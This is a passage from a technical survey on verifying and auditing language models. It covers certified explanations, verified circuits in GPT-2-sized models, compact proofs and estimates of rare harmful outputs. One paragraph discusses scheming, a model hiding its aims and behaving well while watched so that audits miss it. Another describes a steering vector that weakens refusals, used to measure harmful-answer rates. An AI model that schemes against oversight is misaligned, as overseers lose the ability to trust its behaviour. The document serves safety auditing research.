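For text inputs, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, built neighbourhoods from similar words. They studied classifiers that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar effects on the label. An explanation is a set of words that guarantees the label while the other words' embeddings vary within specified limits.

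If the free words can vary without limit, the only sufficient reason is usually the whole text. Even when each embedding could move by only 0.1, the smallest explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" included all ten words. In most experiments, the researchers therefore let each free word range over the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its k nearest words. For k = 15 and 20 free words, the guarantee covers at least 15^20 texts, or about 3 × 10^23.

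They computed the smallest explanations for texts of up to 100 words, using verifiers and a hitting-set search similar to the one for circuits in the previous section. They also tested Anchor's if-then rules. For a fully connected network classifying film reviews, the rules had an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of them guaranteed the label throughout the boxes, and none did for a convolutional network.

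These guarantees cover replacing words in place, not inserting, deleting or reordering them, and the networks were not transformers. A single arXiv search found no later work that computes such certified word sets for a language model, but it could easily have missed some. Two papers from September 2026 instead certify facts about a language model's internals.

### Certificates inside GPT-2

Earlier research identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name. For each head, they tried to prove that its strongest attention stays on the same token when all the token embeddings vary within a radius ε.

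Their proofs use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weight on token 1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, on token 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and on token 3 between 0.2 and 0.4. The three minimums add up to 1, so each weight must equal its minimum, and token 1 leads token 2 by 0.2. Without the constraint on the sum, these ranges would allow tokens 1 and 2 to tie at 0.5.

One of the heads, 0.10, behaved as described on all 60 unaltered sentences. Zhang and colleagues certified it on all 60 at a radius of 0.0005 and on 57 at 0.001. The other, 0.1, behaved as described on only 36 sentences, and they could certify it on one. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the attention moves, because the bounds may be too loose. But the results suggest that the two heads differ in stability even though they share a label.

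The researchers estimate that the neighbourhoods' radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates cover no other text. For deeper layers, part of the error bound comes from sampling, with a safety factor added, so those results are not strictly proofs, although attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample.

Many explanations of language models describe a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far the replacement and the model can differ. Their proofs cover neighbourhoods built from paraphrases, in which each word's embedding can lie anywhere in the region spanned by its synonyms. In GPT-2, the proved difference grows in later layers. Attacks find that the real difference grows too, so the verifier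 is not the only cause of the growth.

Retraining one sparse autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the proved difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after a paraphrase. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may partly explain this, since its predicted next token changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

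Verifiers can't yet follow a set of paraphrases through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new set of activations at each layer and check the layers separately. An auditor would need a bound on the final logits, as in the margin rule described earlier, to extend a safety guarantee from the replacement to the model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the whole input domain instead of one input. They write a program that computes a number from a model's weights, and they prove that for any weights this number is at most the model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. They measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

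The method works for any score averaged over inputs. For example, an auditor could score a reply 1 if it avoids the unwanted behaviour B and 0 if it shows B.

The simplest program runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes too long for all but the smallest input domains. A faster program has to skip inputs, and an explanation of how the model works can justify skipping them.

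Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers with one layer, one attention head and no neurons. Each model reads K numbers and should output the largest. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so on the input (10, 30, 50, 20) nearly all the attention goes to 50, and the head copies 50 to the output.

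One of the shorter proofs relies on the head's output being a weighted average. For (10, 30, 50, 20), the proof only has to check simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and contain at most one other value from the original. Examples are (10, 10, 50, 20), (30, 30, 50, 20), and their reorderings. If the model is correct on all the simpler inputs, it must be correct on the original.

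The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies in total. The table shows some of them, with the bound averaged over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2^21 | 34.9% |

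The averaging trick reduces the slack that comes from bounding parts of a model separately. Suppose one part adds 10y to the correct answer's lead, where y is 0 or 1, and another adds −10y + z, where z is −1 or 1. The sum is z, so it is never below −1. Minimising each part separately gives 0 at y = 0 and −11 at y = 1, so the combined bound is −11, even though y cannot take both values at once. The trick moves the second part's average for each y, which is −10y, into the first part. The parts become 0 and z, and their minimums add up to the correct bound of −1.

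A 95.31% accuracy bound still allows about 787,000 wrong answers. But the proof that checks simpler inputs also establishes which inputs the model is guaranteed to answer correctly, so it resembles the covers discussed earlier, with about 5% of the domain left uncovered.

### How small errors ruin a bound

A proof must allow for the worst case in everything its explanation leaves out. The attention scores in these models depend on a product of several weight matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates that product well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that all the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

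This problem gets worse with depth. A later paper on compact proofs, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in the layer,

where K is now the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01, the bound after the last layer is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1) = 40.95. The real error could be far smaller, since errors often cancel, but a proof needs a reason why they cancel.

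Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of bounding the worst case, which would mean giving up certainty.

### Later work on compact proofs

Compact proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how two research teams gave incompatible accounts of how a network performs group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned its own explanation and the earlier ones into proofs of the networks' accuracy. A better explanation should yield a proof of higher accuracy with the same amount of computation, or of the same accuracy with less. The paper concluded that the earlier accounts did not fully explain the networks' behaviour.

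Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations in general, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. However, the bound also depends on the proof writer's skill. The averaging trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer, so a low bound may come from a clumsy proof even when the explanation is good.

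Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but represents the activations of many layers with one set of features. In principle, a general method could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

The recipe gives meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons in a small language model that writes simple stories. For the whole model, the errors are so large that the bound is useless. Much of the difficulty comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

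AI systems could also search for explanations and proofs, since a checker can validate a result regardless of who produced it. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests a simple form of this. Small language models look for a minimal sufficient reason for a yes/no decision without seeing the rule behind it. In up to 30 turns, they can request the decision for another input or have an exact checker test a candidate set. These models write the explanations and are not themselves being explained. The compounding errors would remain a problem even for a very good AI proof writer if no short argument shows that they cancel.

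### A verified circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani changes the model until a proof is feasible. The main task is to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, whichever matches the opening one. Somani defines four properties for a circuit on a declared set of prompts:

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
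- **Invariance:** changing irrelevant parts of a prompt doesn't change the circuit's choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which deleting it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same when each of the final activations, which determine the logits, changes by up to ε.

All four consider only the two quotation marks, so some other token could still have a higher logit than both.

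Somani first verified the properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters, on a task with quotation marks and a similar task with square and curly brackets. Each task had 128 inputs. Verifying a model the size of GPT-2 small required changes to the architecture, because several standard operations are difficult for solvers to handle.

| Standard part | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights | Sparsemax | made of straight-line pieces, with many weights exactly zero |
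| GELU, the neurons' activation function | LeakyReLU | made of two straight lines |
| LayerNorm, which rescales activations by a factor that depends on the input | A fixed rescaling | no division or square root that depends on the input |
| Learned attention scores in selected heads | A short program that selects tokens by identity and position | no products of two unknown values |

The first three changes raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 3.134 to 3.206. Removing LayerNorm accounted for only 0.009 of that increase.

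Somani then looked for circuits by ordinary methods, selecting them on one set of prompts and testing them on new ones.

| Prompts for selection | New prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The final bracket circuit was correct on every new prompt, but it contained 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so as an explanation it leaves out almost nothing. Both tasks require the model to find an opening mark and copy its type, so a model may use a large circuit even for a simple task.

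After the last quotation circuit missed one prompt, Somani stopped searching for circuits and built one. The domain consists of the 1,280 prompts from the last round, so no new prompts remained for testing. Somani replaced two attention heads with programs and retrained the model to restore its accuracy. But the retrained model no longer depended on the programs, and removing both changed none of its choices.

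Somani therefore froze the rest of the model and trained only the weights that carry the programs' output. Removing the programs also removes everything those weights contribute, so this training can't create a new way around the programs.

The final circuit's three connections run from the token embeddings to the first layer of neurons, from those neurons to one program head, and from that head to the logits. Somani verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in 66.61 seconds. Deleting any one of the connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.

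The robustness proof uses a simple formula. With two candidate tokens, the largest safe change to the final activations is

radius = (lead of the chosen token) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights).

For example, if the lead were 2 and the sum 100, every change below 0.02 would be safe. The smallest radius across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015, above the required 0.01.

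Verification is fast because almost every value is known once the prompt is fixed. An earlier version of the method took about 494 seconds just to build the formula for one prompt, or more than a week for all 1,280 prompts.

### What the quotation proof covers

Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts is enough to check the circuit's choices. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant text, invariance follows from equivalence, so it adds nothing. The proof mainly adds exact arithmetic and robustness to infinitely many changes, but those changes affect activations just before the logits and need not correspond to any other prompt.

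The solver also found a counterexample outside the domain, an artificial input from an older set with a maximum length of three. The guarantee therefore can't extend to every prompt with an open quotation mark.

The model also has a backup route. Before Somani installed the programs, removing the two original heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. Removing the programs from the final model leaves the same number correct. The verified circuit is sufficient for closing quotations, but deleting its program head would not stop the model from closing them.

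Somani states that the proof verifies a constructed artifact, not the original model's mechanism. It does not show that the original model's attention heads follow the program or that the model contains a three-connection circuit. Somani has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

Another method in the same paper leaves the circuit unchanged. It trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, then uses a solver to compare that network with a program proposed as an explanation. In one test on quotation marks, a program matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found an exception. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit produced a single quotation mark and the program produced a double one. The method can refute an explanation, but a proof that the program matches the network applies to the circuit only where the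 network imitates it exactly.

### Checking each step of an explanation

To tell apart explanations that reach the same outputs by different steps, like the XOR algorithms in the previous section, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. They require four conditions, which they call axioms, to hold at every step with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

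- The program, run from the input up to this step, reaches the state that the network reaches.
- The step gives the correct next state when it starts from the network's actual previous state.
- Replacing all of the network up to this point with the program leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing only this part of the network leaves the output unchanged.

Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If 20 steps were each wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

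Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x1 or not x2", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first layer identifies the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to particular solutions. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

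A simple description of the neurons lists the solutions that activate each one, while a more detailed description uses decision trees and allows some solutions to suppress a neuron. The table gives 95% upper confidence limits on the error rates.

| Test | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron states differ from the real ones | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's output changes when the explanation replaces the layers up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

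A test of outputs alone would favour the simple version, although that version describes the neurons less accurately. The results also depend on which internal states count as the same. For a network that performs modular addition, an existing explanation matched the network on every test input when the researchers treated states with the same later effects as equal, but on none when they compared one step's values rounded to one decimal place.

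Checking the axioms takes little computation because it requires only a sample of inputs. But the axioms allow an error rate of ε, so an explanation could satisfy all four and still be wrong on every prompt that triggers B. Compact proofs avoid this by counting as a failure every input on which the model isn't proven correct, but their bounds are often too low to be useful.

### Transformers as automata and programs

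An auditor could translate a transformer into a kind of program that is easier to analyse, instead of explaining it step by step. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, use an automaton with a finite number of states. Each token moves the automaton between states with certain weights, which determine a score for the whole text.

Automata can summarise some behaviours compactly. In the earlier example, covering the even strings of 20 bits took 524,288 sufficient reasons. An automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to recognise even strings of any length.

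The translation begins with a single attention head. The head's output is a weighted average of values from the text, which one can compute from two running totals. If two tokens have values of 10 and 20 and attention weights in the ratio 1 to 3, the totals are 10 + 60 = 70 and 1 + 3 = 4, and the average is 17.5. (The published construction divides by the total weight twice, but omitting the last division corrects it.)

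The next step is to build a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows, a small automaton can reproduce the table. Otherwise, the automaton only approximates it.

This is far from a method for verifying language models. The proof covers one attention layer with no neurons, and the running totals depend on the last token because that token determines the attention weights. The table also grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, it has about 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the translation on a real transformer.

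They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs have nearly the same distribution as those of a known automaton. Such a test could miss rare behaviour. Under their measure of distance, a model within 0.001 of an automaton that never produces B could still produce B once in 2,000 outputs.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work from the start with programs written in C-RASP, a small language for counting how often conditions have held earlier in a text. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets by counting opening and closing brackets. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

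Their software learns such programs from examples and translates them into a form that an existing verifier can check. Learning and verifying together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark program. A successful proof covers texts of every length, not just a fixed set like Somani's 1,280 prompts. But no method can decide every question about C-RASP programs, so the verifier may fail to give an answer.

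Theoretical results link the language to what transformers can learn, but Jiang and colleagues don't extract their programs from trained transformers. A proof about a program therefore applies to a particular transformer only if someone also proves that the two agree.

### Explaining a trained model or building a verifiable one

The main argument for explaining trained models is that people already use them. A proof about a rebuilt model helps someone who keeps using the original only if a further proof bounds the difference between the two. The experiments show that it is hard to explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained. The exact bracket circuit needed every attention head, and the crosscoder proofs gave no useful bound even for a small story-writing model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and verified circuit discovery still work only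 on small models.

Building a transformer to be verified makes proofs much easier, and in Somani's experiment the changes to the architecture raised prediction error only slightly. The same survey of related work describes Transformer Programs, which restrict a transformer and its training so that the result can be converted directly into a program. An auditor then doesn't have to recover the program from arbitrary weights.

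But someone must state the desired behaviour precisely. It is easy to write a program for "choose the quotation mark that matches the opening one", but not for "refuse harmful requests". Jiang and colleagues learn the program from examples, so nobody has to write it by hand, but the auditor still needs a precise property to verify.

A verified part also has to control every route to the behaviour. The backup route in Somani's model did no harm, because it usually produced the correct quotation mark too. If the task were to refuse harmful requests, an unverified route could produce an answer where the verified circuit would produce a refusal. To exclude B, a developer would have to route every output through the verified part or verify the other routes as well.

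Somani suggests the building method might work on ordinary pretrained models, because the verifier does not have to represent the frozen parts outside the circuit. This would make the method easier to scale, but the proof would not cover those parts, any of which could produce B.

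## Statistical certificates and estimates of rare outputs

The simplest substitute for a proof is a large random test. Suppose an auditor draws n requests from a declared distribution and the model never shows B. If B had probability p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, or about 5% when p = 3/n. After three million requests without B, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that B occurs less than once in a million requests. This bound applies to that distribution, and lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion requests without B. Most methods that target such small probabilities with fewer runs produce an estimate rather than a bound.

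### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep a guarantee but apply it to the explanation instead of the behaviour. Programs that search for circuits start from a set of example inputs, and changing a few examples can change the circuit they return. The method of Anani and colleagues works with any such program:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the example set, deleting each example from each copy with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
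2. Run the search program on every copy.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, and rule it out if it is absent from more than 95%. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The last step allows for sampling error, so the results hold with 99.9% confidence. The certificate covers edits to the example set, where one edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits it tolerates is

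r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del), rounded down,

where τ is the voting threshold and p_del the deletion probability. For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1.

Suppose a component appears in 95% of the circuits and someone replaces one example. That example is missing from 60% of the copies, so their circuits stay the same. In the worst case, the circuits from the other 40% all lose the component, and its share falls from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. A second replacement could push it below half.

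Anani and colleagues state that the decision about the component would stay the same after the edit. This is slightly too strong, because the formula guarantees only that most of the circuits would still contain the component. Suppose the search program keeps a component unless one particular request is among the examples. Without that request, the component appears in every circuit. Adding the request lowers its share to 60%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain.

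The experiments used image classifiers and GPT-2 small. The table shows some results for the classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2, with each circuit at the size where it was most accurate.

| Task | Accuracy: full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size: ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
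| GPT-2, completing names | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers, new kinds of prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The largest increase in accuracy (56%) and the largest reduction in circuit size (80%) come from different tasks. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose most, the circuit shrank by only 15%.

The image accuracies are also easy to misread, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so they disagree on most images. The circuits may have isolated neurons that respond to the right features, but they poorly predict what the unmodified model will do.

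A stable circuit can still be wrong. A search program that returned the same ten neurons for every model and every example set would pass the vote perfectly. Stability can also hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a circuit for refusals comes from 200 refused requests, and the auditor then finds one harmful request that the model answers. Adding it to the examples is a single edit, so every certified component would keep its majority. The certificate would still show that the explanation doesn't depend on any one example, even though that one request could make a safety assurance fail.

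Larger certificates don't change this. Anani and colleagues report certificates that tolerate up to 59 edits. With a 95% threshold, tolerating 59 edits requires deleting about 99% of the examples from each copy, which is practical only for large example sets.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about directly estimating the probability of a behaviour, in this case that a chosen token gets the highest logit. Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters.

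The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. The estimation methods were limited to roughly 65,000 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually find no instances of the chosen token.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common, and gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. Suppose a trigger occurs in one request in a million, and the auditor draws from a distribution in which it occurs half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so 500 occurrences in 1,000 draws give the correct estimate of 0.000001.

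This is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can miss most of the risk. Suppose a second trigger occurs in one request in 100,000 but in only one of every billion draws from the auditor's distribution. A draw containing it would count as 10,000 and correct the average, but 1,000 draws will almost never include one. The auditor would then report 0.000001 when the true probability is 0.000011.

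*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a target token without searching for triggers. The better of the two versions tested, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

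Suppose four runs give the parts (3,0), (−3,0), (0,3) and (0,−3), and the token appears when the two parts add up to more than 5. None of the four runs produces the token. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 16 combinations, and only 3 with 3 produces it, so the estimate is 1/16. This is correct if the two parts vary independently, but the true probability is zero if the model only ever produces these four activations. The parts are uncorrelated in both cases, so a lack of correlation doesn't justify the estimate.

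Importance sampling did better in these tests. Under Wu and Hilton's loss function, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. On the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method averaged a loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

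They remain interested in extrapolation because a probability can be easy to estimate even when searching for triggers is impractical. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random would still give the probability of that output.

### Adaptive splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and distributions to test adaptive splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The program starts with 2,000 final activations and scores each by how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit. It discards the worst 60% and copies the rest until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a score below the cutoff for that round.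 It repeats these steps until the target token has the highest logit. If 40% are kept each round, an event that takes 23 rounds has an estimated probability of 0.4^23, or about 7 in 10 billion.

They also introduce a new loss function. Importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no trigger, and the 2024 loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. The new loss stays finite, and users can choose how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions. Lower is better, and only figures for the same penalty setting are comparable.

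| Model | Equal costs: QLD | Equal costs: splitting | Underestimates cost more: QLD | Underestimates cost more: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling did far worse than both, reversing the 2024 result. The likely reasons are that Parulekar and Liu didn't rescale the estimates using the true probabilities and that they fixed a bug in QLD that had made it look worse.

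QLD performs best when underestimates are penalized more heavily because it tends to estimate too high, which might seem the safer error for an auditor. It must also sometimes estimate far too low, because its average penalties in that setting are 2,017 and 857, and even a millionfold overestimate is penalized by only about 13 points.

Repeating a run doesn't reveal such errors. Repeated estimates for the same token usually agreed closely, but the error varied greatly between tokens. Its standard deviation across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to about 1,300 for splitting, depending on the model and distribution, and from a factor of 4 to 63 for QLD.

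Much of the error in the worst cases seems to come from an assumption about extreme activations. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and the shape of its tails is a guess. In a test on hexadecimal text with 12 target tokens, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the default shape, compared with 11 with a normal distribution. An auditor who didn't know the true probabilities couldn't tell which shape to use.

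The true values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at equal compute. They state that their estimates are not certified bounds and that some activations the program visits may not correspond to any text. The tests cover only single tokens after random strings, in models with at most four layers.

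### Rare answers to a single prompt

Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given request. They sent 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

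One method estimates the probability of a rare harmful answer from fewer samples by using importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. It creates this version by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes refusals less likely, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. About 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

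These estimates are more relevant to safety than the single-token tests because they come from full answers by real chat models. But each estimate covers only one wording of one request, and an automated judge grades the answers. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They also extrapolate from a set of requests to unseen ones, which again gives a forecast rather than a bound.

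### The presumption of independence

QLD treats two quantities as independent when nothing is known to connect them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) aims to turn this assumption into a general method of reasoning. The default estimate of the probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and the estimate changes when someone points out a connection between them.

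Suppose two safety filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000. If we assume they fail independently, we estimate that both miss the same harmful request one time in a million. Then someone shows that both filters always miss requests in Welsh, which make up one harmful request in 2,000. The estimate rises 500-fold, to about one in 2,000, though we still assume that the filters fail independently on requests in other languages.

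Christiano and colleagues apply the idea to a small logic circuit with three random yes/no inputs. Treating all its gates as independent gives a 30/64 (47%) chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input, and tracking the correlation between those gates would improve it.

They call a program that makes such estimates a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their basic requirements, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

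### Why ask for less than a proof?

A heuristic estimate has to account only for the connections someone has noticed, whereas a proof has to rule out all the others. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. If each of the 2^256 inputs has an independent 1 in 2^256 chance of producing that output, the probability that at least one produces it is about 63%. Proving the answer would require finding such an input or ruling out every candidate.

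The same difference applies to the small errors that ruined the bounds of compact proofs. In the worst case, 10,000 errors of 0.01 add up to 100, but if they are independent and average zero, the total is typically around 1. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a heuristic explanation of the small transformers used in the compact proofs work. The explanation approximates the errors instead of bounding them, so its estimate is much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

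The strongest numerical results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the averages and correlations of a network's activations layer by layer, with corrections for departures from a bell curve, instead of running inputs through the network. In one test, they estimated how often an output neuron exceeds a threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling could draw 5,695 inputs, too few to estimate probabilities below about one in 5,700. Their method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller.

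This shows that analysing weights can beat sampling for rare events, at least when the weights have no learned structure and the inputs are normally distributed. Accuracy also declines with depth. At this width, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues call trained and deliberately sabotaged networks a key challenge, and expect to need a record of the training, or of how someone chose the weights, to handle them.

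According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, these explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because they are meant to help an algorithm calculate an estimate.

### Wrong without warning

The main objection is that you can't tell from the estimate whether it misses a connection. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N, or roughly 5,200 up to a million. The actual count is 8,169, so the estimate is reasonable.

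The same argument gives roughly 5,200 pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The argument also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

An additional valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the default estimate was closer. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who selects arguments to mislead will usually succeed. An auditor would therefore have to search for arguments independently of a developer who wants the model approved.

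A trained model may also contain connections that are hard to notice. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this problem for scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well while developers are watching. If the scheming doesn't affect the model's measured performance, an explanation of that performance could leave it out. In the same discussion, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that they now had much clearer answers to most of these questions.

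### Comparison with a δ-sufficient reason

A δ-sufficient reason for "not B" with no fixed features means that B has a probability of at most 1 − δ. Low-probability estimation and heuristic estimators are meant to calculate that probability. They could also help with reasons that fix some features. An auditor could hold certain phrases in a request constant, draw the rest at random and estimate how often B still occurs, which would give an estimate of δ for those phrases.

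| Method | What varies | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proved δ-sufficient reason | inputs from a declared distribution that share the fixed features | the output stays the same with probability at least δ |
| Random test without failures | inputs from a declared distribution | B is rarer than 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Certified circuit | the example set, by up to r edits | each certified component keeps its majority, with 99.9% confidence |
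| Importance sampling, QLD, splitting | inputs from a declared distribution, or answers to one prompt | an estimate of B's probability, with no proved limit on its error |
| Heuristic estimator | inputs from a declared distribution | an estimate based on the connections known so far |

The threshold τ in *Certified Circuits* and δ are both frequencies under random changes, but τ is measured across altered example sets and δ across inputs. So we can't infer how the model answers 95% of requests from a component appearing in 95% of the circuits.

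The lack of an error limit matters most when the target probability is very small. If an estimate of one in a billion is 1,000 times too low, the true rate is one in a million. Errors of that size occurred in the tests of splitting.

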